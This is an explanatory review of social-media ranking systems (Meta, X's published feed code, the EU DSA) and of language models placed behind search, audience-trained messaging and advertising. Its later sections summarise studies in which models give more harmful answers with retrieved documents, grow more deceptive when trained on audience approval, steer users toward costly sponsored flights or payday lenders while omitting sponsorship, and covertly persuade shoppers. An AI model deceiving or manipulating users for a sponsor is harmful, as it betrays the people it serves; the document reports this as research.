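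According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, updated in April 2025, the company no longer demotes fact-checked posts for people in the United States, except for certain hoaxes such as commercial ones. Elsewhere it may still demote posts that fact-checkers rate false, altered or partly false. If an account repeatedly shares false or altered content, Meta demotes all of that account's posts for 90 days. Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* still lists clickbait, unoriginal content and misinformation among the content it demotes.

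Iyer (2025) argues in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* that fact-checking was always too small to matter much. Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, cites an estimate of only 302 US fact-checks in January 2020. That number understates the programme's reach, because Meta also applied ratings to near-identical posts. But Iyer is more concerned about whether Meta will restore the engagement weights it had removed for sensitive topics, since those weights affect far more posts. Meta doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it will.

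Community Notes has grown since then. In September 2026 Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and said that over 200 million people in the US had seen one in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Meta's figure of 200 million doesn't show how many people saw the misleading posts without a note.

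Meta is testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and may end professional fact-checking there. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, had warned in March 2026 that notes might be too few and too slow to deal with harmful misinformation. In September it asked Meta to keep fact-checkers alongside notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, but with less money, according to media reports cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

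## X's For You feed: published code and measured effects

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's ranking formula comes from leaks. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You, so anyone can see how the components connect. Researchers have also measured what the feed shows people, though mostly on versions X has since replaced.

Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in January 2026 to publish all the code that recommends posts and ads and update it every four weeks. The first release, on January 20, contained no scoring weights, trained model or advertising code, according to PPC Land (2026). A second release followed in May. The third, on August 13, added the weights and the policy filters and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

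### From a few thousand posts to 35

A request draws on two main sources. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches the rest of the platform with a two-tower model like Instagram's. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide published with the May code, lists ten filters that run before any scoring. They remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts, among others, but none of them checks whether a post is harmful.

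A second Phoenix model, adapted from the Grok language model, then predicts what the user will do with each remaining post. The May guide lists 15 actions, from liking a post to reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about 60 predictions. The stack combines the predictions in the usual weighted sum.

This model scores each post independently of the other candidates, which lets X store scores and reuse them for up to three minutes. Independent scoring also avoids the unfairness that Dwork and colleagues found when scores depend on the other candidates, but the adjustments after scoring reintroduce that dependence. If an author has several posts among the candidates, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, down to a minimum of 25%. A later step favours posts that differ from the others in the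 list. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.

The stack selects the 50 highest-ranked posts and only then checks them against X's policies. It shows 35, so the check can remove up to 15 without leaving the feed short.

The policy check has two sets of rules. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow go through 26 checks that aren't applied to posts from followed accounts. One is a spam classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. X can justify the difference, since someone who follows an account has asked to see its posts. But the same post can be blocked for one user and shown to another, so a statement such as "X filters out likely spam" is true of only part of the feed. Similar statements about Facebook have the same limit, because it has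 separate standards for suggested posts.

X changes even the checked list before displaying it. It adds ads, account suggestions and prompts, and its default ad code can reorder ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside suitable ones.

### How replies can outweigh reports

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights in the August release. A predicted like counts for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply or quote for 5 and sharing a copied link for 20. The negative weights are −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

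The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already done so. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score. Some readers divided the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day to correct them.

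The table applies four of the real weights to two invented posts.

| Action | Weight | Holiday photo: chance | Holiday photo: points | Inflammatory post: chance | Inflammatory post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 8% | 0.400 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
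| **Total** | | | **0.051** | | **0.168** |

The inflammatory post is 50 times as likely to be reported as the photo, yet it scores more than three times as high. If it comes from a stranger and the photo comes from a friend, the discount on strangers' posts lowers its score to 0.126, still about two and a half times the photo's. Its chance of being reported would have to rise from 0.05% to about 0.09% for the two posts to tie.

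The inflammatory post ranks higher because of the formula's weights. The penalty for a predicted report cancels the credit for a predicted reply only if a report is at least one forty-seventh as likely as a reply. The formula also gives a furious reply the same credit as a friendly one. The policy check might still remove the post, but only if it breaks a rule.

X has since changed how it treats replies. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, because angry replies led to more of it. He said that X had responded in July by giving the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. There seems to be no outside measurement of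 that fall.

The August code shows a smaller change than "15x" suggests. It adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, so the weight quadruples. Suppose a friend's post has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. It used to score 0.125, just below the stranger's inflammatory post at 0.126. It now scores 0.425, so the stranger's post ranks below it even though that post's score hasn't changed. However, if a friend writes the inflammatory post, its score rises from 0.168 to 1.368. The change can therefore move ragebait from strangers down the feed and ragebait from friends up.

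The weights have kept changing. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the latest code, the penalty for "not interested" had grown to −55.72 by December. The weight of a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes in August to 79, though Mick presents it as harsher.

Mick also describes a more direct remedy, a Grok-based spam check that now labels posts that push people to reply. A labelled post is meant to get no points for predicted replies. If the inflammatory post had this label, its score would drop to −0.232 and it would rank below every post with a positive score. But the last switch that connects the label to the ranking isn't in the public code. Mick thinks it is probably on. If it is off, the labels don't change the ranking, much like Facebook's failed demotions.

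### What isn't in the repository

*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release, lists what X left out, including the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the prompts for the Grok-based classifiers, the ad auction and the code that builds each user's history. X also replaced several of the severity cut-offs in its policy filters with the placeholder 9.99, so readers can see that a rule exists but not how bad a post must be for it to apply. The equivalent cut-off at Meta was its 95% threshold for banning advertisers.

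The published weights may not be the ones every user gets, either. According to nisalrenuja's (2026) walkthrough of the May code, the weights are runtime switches, which X can change without installing new code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* reports that, after Twitter's first release in 2023, the company had updated the weights file once by the time the essay appeared.

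The most important omission is the live model, because it now makes most of the decisions. X says it has removed every hand-written rule for judging relevance and now relies on the transformer instead. *x-algo* (2026), another reading of the May code, found that the ranker uses post and user identities and engagement history, not the text of posts. The architecture doesn't show whether the ranker has learned to favour angry posts or one political side. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) quotes a comment that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his worldview into the algorithm, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform, and that is enough.

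X did release a small trained version of Phoenix in May, which outsiders can run. It has only two layers, and its predictions may not match the full model's. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published. A new tool, Under the Hood, provides a partial check by letting some users download a summary of the labels X has applied to their account and posts in the past month.

### Comparing the feed with what people want

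The best-known audit of the feed predates all of this code. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had about 800 US Twitter users rate posts in February 2023. They collected the top posts from each user's algorithmic timeline and the most recent posts from the accounts that user followed, then asked the same questions about both sets. Because each user rated both sets, differences between users couldn't explain the result.

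Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological timeline. Readers said the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts it picked for them.

The audit also tested ranking the same posts by how much each participant said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers by favouring posts that people agreed with.

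The chronological timeline used for comparison is not a neutral standard, because it favours whoever posts most. The study measured what the feed showed in a few sessions and did not measure how the feed changed users over time.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party or which party they identified with.

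Switching the ranker off did not end its influence, because it had already changed the list of accounts that users followed, which is an input to another component. A short A/B test that removed the ranker would have found little effect and might have led a team to conclude that it was harmless.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reordering X's feed. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 volunteers used a browser extension. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. Seeing more or fewer of these posts shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The shift was small, but the extension only reordered posts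 that X had already selected. The researchers did not need X's code or permission.

The most recent study appeared in August 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports its main finding, that the feed learns what people hate and shows them more of it. The effect was stronger for people who identified as Democrats, though it is unclear why. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, traced the problem to differences between types of engagement, which fits Bier's explanation about replies. Bier objects that X changed the reply weight after the study, so the study's numbers may not describe the current feed.

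Northwestern University (2026) describes an attempt to design a better ranking, a "diversified" feed that lowered the rank of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. Researchers compared it with a chronological feed and an engagement-based feed built to resemble those of X and Meta. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Because the engagement feed was an imitation, the experiment is better evidence about what a ranking could achieve than about X.

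### What a reader of the code could have predicted

Some of these findings are predictable from the formula. Replies count for ten times as much as likes, whatever their tone, so posts that provoke arguments are likely to do well. Amnesty International (2025) made this kind of prediction from the code that was public before Phoenix. It connected the design to the spread of false claims on X that a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker had carried out the attack that preceded the 2024 riots in the UK. But no one can tell from the code alone how much the ranking added to what people would have seen and shared anyway.

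A reader could also have guessed from the code that users wouldn't always like the result. The formula mostly predicts what a person will do, and people often reply to posts they wish they hadn't seen. The main exception is "Not interested", which few people use. But a reader couldn't have worked out the size of the problem from the code, because the gap of ten percentage points in angry political posts depended on the trained model, the posts available that month and the people reading them.

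The rightward shift in the seven-week experiment would have been much harder to foresee. A ranker can produce such a shift without any rule about politics if conservative activists attract more of the actions that the formula rewards, or if the model learns a similar pattern from its training data. So the absence of a political rule from the published code is no evidence that the feed is politically neutral.

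The published code is most useful for explaining a measured effect and choosing what to change. Someone who knows that the feed promotes hostile posts can look up the reply weight, propose a lower one and calculate how it would reorder a given set of posts. X's engineers then have to test the new weight in an experiment, because people will reply to different posts once the feed changes, and the model will learn from those replies.

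### The EU's duty on the whole service

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates a service as a whole rather than its individual components. Its strictest rules apply to platforms, including X, that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their service, such as harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. They must consider how recommender systems, content moderation and ad selection influence those risks, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

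Under the DSA, a platform can't rely on an accurate policy filter if its ranker still spreads harmful posts that the filter allows. But unlike the US housing settlement with Meta, the DSA doesn't set a numerical target. A platform must show that it assessed the risk properly and responded reasonably, and both are open to argument. An auditor can also find the paperwork adequate without measuring what users see.

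The European Commission's case against TikTok shows how it applies the duty to a recommender. In November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that TikTok neither assessed this effect adequately nor did enough to reduce it. The alleged harm comes from the sequence of videos. It could occur even if the recommender predicted people's viewing correctly and each video was acceptable by itself, so a test of single videos would miss it. TikTok disputes the finding, which isn't final.

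The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, and in January 2025 it ordered the company to hand over internal documents about its recommender. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for other breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate public database of ads and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The obstacles to data access are indirectly relevant to ranking, because outside researchers need data to measure the feed. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of the recommender to cover the switch to a Grok-based system.

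MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA. The plan appears to respond to the December 2025 fine, so we learn little about the ranking from its approval. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have announced any decision on whether X properly assessed the risks of its recommender. Unlike outside readers of the code, the Commission can demand the live model's test results, the hidden cut-offs and the records of X's own experiments.

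## Language models placed behind search, ranking and advertising

X adapted its ranker from a language model, but that ranker only predicts what users will do. In chatbots and AI search, a language model writes the text people read, and other components choose the material it is given and sometimes the products it promotes. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and often test them by sending a question and checking the answer. Several experiments have examined how models trained this way behave when a search stage supplies documents, when they are rewarded in training for an audience's approval, or when a sponsor pays for a recommendation. Most of these experiments measure harmful or deceptive text, not fairness.

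### Harmful answers from harmless documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search stage finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the language model uses them to answer. RAG gives a model access to recent or private information and reduces the number of facts it makes up. RAG might also seem likely to make the model safer if the documents are trustworthy.

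*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested how retrieval affects the safety of eleven models, using 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question without documents and again with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and a separate model judged whether the answers were unsafe. Retrieval markedly changed the results for eight of the eleven models, with large increases in unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

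Harmful documents explain little of this. Two models checked the search results, which came in sets of five paragraphs, and found harmful information in only 5.3% of the sets. The table shows how often five of the tested models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
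| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

The overall rate for Llama-3-8B is an average of the last two columns, weighted by how often each case occurred:

**94.7% × 7.9% + 5.3% × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%**

A perfect filter on the documents would have reduced the failure rate only to about 7.9%, still some 26 times the rate without retrieval. A model that almost never fails alone can therefore fail much more often with retrieval, even when the documents pass inspection. However, the researchers counted a document as unsafe only if both checking models agreed that it was, so some of the "safe" sets may have contained harmful information.

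An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe documents. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as using a document about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In others, it added harmful details from its own training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly involves questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources.

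Gemma's low rate is misleading because it seemed safe partly by being bad at using documents. In a separate test, it refused 22.2% of harmless questions that came with documents. The other models stayed in much the same order from safest to least safe when retrieval was added. Testing the models without retrieval was therefore a reasonable way to choose between them, but it gave a poor estimate of how often the chosen model would fail with retrieval.

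### What the documents need to contain

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the effect of a document's topic from the effect of its contents. They left out the search stage and gave five small open models documents chosen for 346 harmful questions. One set of documents contained the answers, another covered the same topics without answering the questions, and a third was unrelated.

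Every model gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the answer and least often when the documents were unrelated. When the documents were on the topic but didn't contain the answer, the rate of unsafe answers was roughly normal or lower for three models, slightly higher for a fourth, and more clearly higher for Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe with either kind of relevant document. A company that chose Qwen over Gemma based on the test without documents would have picked the less safe model for a search product.

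When given unrelated documents, the models often declined because they couldn't find the information rather than because they objected to the request. A RAG system with a poor search engine can therefore seem safe, then become less safe when another team improves the search.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a larger effect using real web pages. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests and scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers scoring at least 3 rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one. Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25. With pages on unrelated topics, the average was 1.72.

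The researchers suggest that reading about a dangerous topic leads the model to draw on what it has already learned. Harmful details in the answers were often missing from the warning pages, which supports this explanation. The two studies also found broadly the same models to be fragile. Warning pages greatly increased the score for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 1.97 to 2.90, but barely changed it for the versions of Gemma and Llama that both teams tested.

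Most commercial models changed much less. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1, although they raised those of two Gemini Flash models by 0.39 and 0.61. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are better evidence that stronger safety training helps than of how current products behave.

### Adding safeguards around the model

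Nawal and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a common safety filter that a platform could run on each page before the model reads it, flagged only 39% of the pages that directly supported the harmful behaviour and 19% of the warning pages. A better page filter wouldn't solve the problem, because a warning page is harmless until someone combines it with a harmful request.

Filtering the finished answers worked much better. It cut the rate of harmful answers to 5.1% with retrieval and 3.6% without, so the gap between them shrank from 18.4 percentage points to 1.5. But the filter wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of acceptable answers, which would make a search product frustrating to use.

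*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that models refused fewer requests on all four of its benchmarks once they could search, and that instructing them to be safe usually reversed only part of the drop. Training the model together with its search tool is more promising. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained small search agents with rewards for usefulness and safety, including the safety of their search queries. These agents produced over 90% fewer harmful outputs than an agent trained only to be useful, and answered ordinary questions about as well.

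### Where retrieval helps

Retrieval can also make answers safer, especially when the main danger is a factual error. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* cites Almanac, a medical system that retrieves from selected sources. Almanac's answers to specialist questions were more factual and safer than those from ChatGPT or Bing.

In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, adding documents raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy on medical questions from 52% to 66%. But the researchers had written the benchmark and could choose documents that suited its questions. They also caution that the result doesn't show the system is safe for clinical use.

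Evidence about news is mixed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares tests from August 2024 and August 2025. The chatbots adopted web search between the two tests. The share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to 0%, and the share they answered by repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

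The share of answers that neither declined nor repeated the claim therefore rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots got worse if the safety property is "never repeat a false claim", but probably got better if it is "correct false claims when asked about them". Search may not be the only cause, because Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that companies had also updated the chatbots to decline less often. By January 2026, the rate of repeated false claims across eleven chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

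A chatbot can also improve on the search results alone. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. It counted a chatbot as failing if it didn't challenge a false narrative, and a search engine as failing if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

### Language models as rankers

A language model can also work earlier in the system, as a reranker that orders the search results. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) tests pointwise rerankers, which score each document separately, and listwise rerankers, which order several documents together. Where a listwise reranker places a document can depend on which other documents the search returned, so Dwork and colleagues' warning about checking each stage separately applies to it.

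The evidence on safety properties in these systems is thin and mostly about fairness. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) cites 2024 research which found that GPT and Llama 2 models gave some groups too little exposure on a public test dataset, with differences of up to 15%. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, reports that older neural rankers had similar preferences, so the problem didn't begin with language models.

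These are model-level tests on fixed data, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that even a fair reranker wouldn't guarantee a fair answer.

### Training a model to win an audience

Retrieval changes what a model reads, but competition for attention can change the model itself if a company trains it on what audiences choose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small open models that wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories.

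For each product, politician or story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

The table shows the results for the second version. A win rate of 50% against the untrained model would mean no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent a product or contain disinformation.

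| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts also increased for both models. The audience preferred certain messages, some of which happened to be less accurate, but nobody rewarded false statements directly.

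The paper's headline percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. Its "188.6%" rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. The sales results are weaker still, since across 1,024 products misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 for Qwen and from about 23 to 27 for Llama. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training, and the version that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

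The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and other demographic traits instead of biographies, training still increased misleading sales pitches and populist language, by 18% and 19% on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

When people compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated shoppers. But they were only asked which description would make them more likely to buy. Real customers can check a claim, return a product or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that these options might discourage fabrication.

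The experiment also leaves out most of a ranking stack, including retrieval and policy filters. It therefore gives some evidence about which way audience feedback pushes a model, but we can't use it to estimate how much more deception users of a live system would see.

An existing OpenAI safeguard blocked El and Zou's attempt to train one of the company's models on election content. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

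### Who chooses the advertisement

Advertising gives a chatbot's owner a direct reason to influence its answers. Google extended ads to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

A company can keep ads separate from answers by having the language model write its answer as usual and another system add an ad that matches the conversation. *LLMAdBench* (2026) attributes this approach to OpenAI and Perplexity. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that OpenAI said its ads would be clearly labelled, separate from the answer and kept away from sensitive topics.

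If the two systems really are separate, a sponsor can't affect the answer, so tests of the model without ads remain a good guide to what it writes. Dwork and Ilvento's fix for ad auctions relied on a similar separation. The ad itself still needs checking, and the systems would no longer be separate if the company later trained the model to increase ad revenue.

The model can also work the promotion into its answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) studies how to do this smoothly, and notes that US Federal Trade Commission policy treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is impartial. Ordinary capability tests would hardly detect such promotion. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

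### A sponsored flight at nearly twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants and suggested, but did not require, that the models favour sponsored airlines. The user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

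In a follow-up, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted each model's choices to a formula that resembles a ranker's weighted sum:

**log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = baseline − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × (commission rate × sponsored fare)**

β measures how much weight the model gives to the cost to the user, and γ measures how much it gives to the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's cost, but less consistently to the commission. This suggests that they were mainly following the instruction to favour sponsors, but did so less often when it would hurt the user more. It also fits the main experiment, in which models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

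Wu and colleagues found no false claims about the flights, but the models often omitted information. When a user asked to book a particular flight and the model brought up a sponsored alternative, it failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. A test that checked only whether each statement was true would have missed these omissions.

In another scenario, a user in financial trouble asked for advice. The model's prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, but only if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time, so a model could receive this instruction and still avoid the harmful recommendation.

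Adding an instruction to protect customers sometimes backfired, so a company that assumed it worked could have made its assistant worse. When told to consider only the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens asking for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations.

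### How shoppers respond

Nobody in those experiments bought a flight, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a real e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Each person used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked them which books the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of each person's guesses that were right, averaged across people, with anyone who noticed no promotion scored as zero.

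| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

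Listing the sponsored books first in the chat had about the same effect as ranking them high on a search page. Letting the model argue for them more than doubled the rate. This is good evidence for keeping ads out of the text the model writes. However, the neutral chatbot still controlled the order of the books, so the advertising wasn't as separate from the model as an ad added after the answer would be.

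The five models tested by Salvi and colleagues didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded people, whereas Wu and colleagues found large differences in how readily models favoured a sponsor. This is probably because Salvi and colleagues firmly ordered the models to persuade, while Wu and colleagues only made a suggestion. A model's reluctance may offer little protection once its owner gives a clear instruction, at least when the product is as harmless as a book.

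The experiment is better evidence of influence than of harm. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the other books. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. But after learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of the people in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money, compared with about 1% of those who had used the search page.

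The labels are the closest thing in the study to a separate safety component. They helped people identify the promoted books, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant. Even if a company proved that its labels always appear, most of its customers might still choose sponsored products.

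## Whether tests of a single model predict the live system

Teams test models before launch because live tests are slow and a bad model can hurt real users. Testing before launch makes sense only if a better score usually leads to a better result once the model runs inside the ranking stack, a quality researchers call predictive validity. Nearly all the data on predictive validity concern clicks, bookings and sales, which companies routinely measure. No company seems to have published the same comparison of test scores with live results for fraud or violence, so the commercial studies are the best available guide.

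### Twenty-three comparisons at Booking.com

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes lessons from about 150 models at the travel site Booking.com. For 23 pairs of models, it compares the improvement in an offline test, which uses recorded data, with the improvement in a live randomised trial. The older model in each pair had already proved its value in an earlier trial. The offline measure was AUC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for rankers. Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point when the right item comes first, half a point when it comes second, and so on. The live measure was a business outcome such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who book.

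The correlation between the offline and live gains was −0.1, according to *Surprise*, Data Science Central's summary of the paper. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose in step, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The size of an offline gain was therefore almost no help in predicting the size of the live gain, and Bernardi and colleagues call offline performance "just a health check".

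With only 23 pairs, this estimate is rough. A standard calculation gives a 90% interval of about −0.44 to 0.26, so a strong positive correlation is unlikely but a weak one is possible. Noise in the trials would also lower the measured correlation. If half the variation in the live results is noise, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.21, which is inside that interval. The trials also compared only promising new models with proven old ones. A wider range of models, including some bad ones, would probably have shown a stronger correlation.

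Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons why a better model might not bring in more bookings. One of their models learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was looking at. Visitors clicked more, presumably to compare the hotels, but booked less.

Old and new models may also agree most of the time. In *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides explaining the paper, Motohashi (2019) gives an example in which the old model is right 80% of the time. The new model corrects half of the old one's mistakes but makes new mistakes in 5% of cases. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the two models give different answers for only 15% of users. Booking.com therefore compares only the users for whom the models disagree.

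Offline accuracy tests also do not measure speed. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, conversions fell by about 0.5%, according to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a blog summary of the paper. A larger, more accurate model can therefore reduce bookings if it slows the site.

### Where offline tests predicted well

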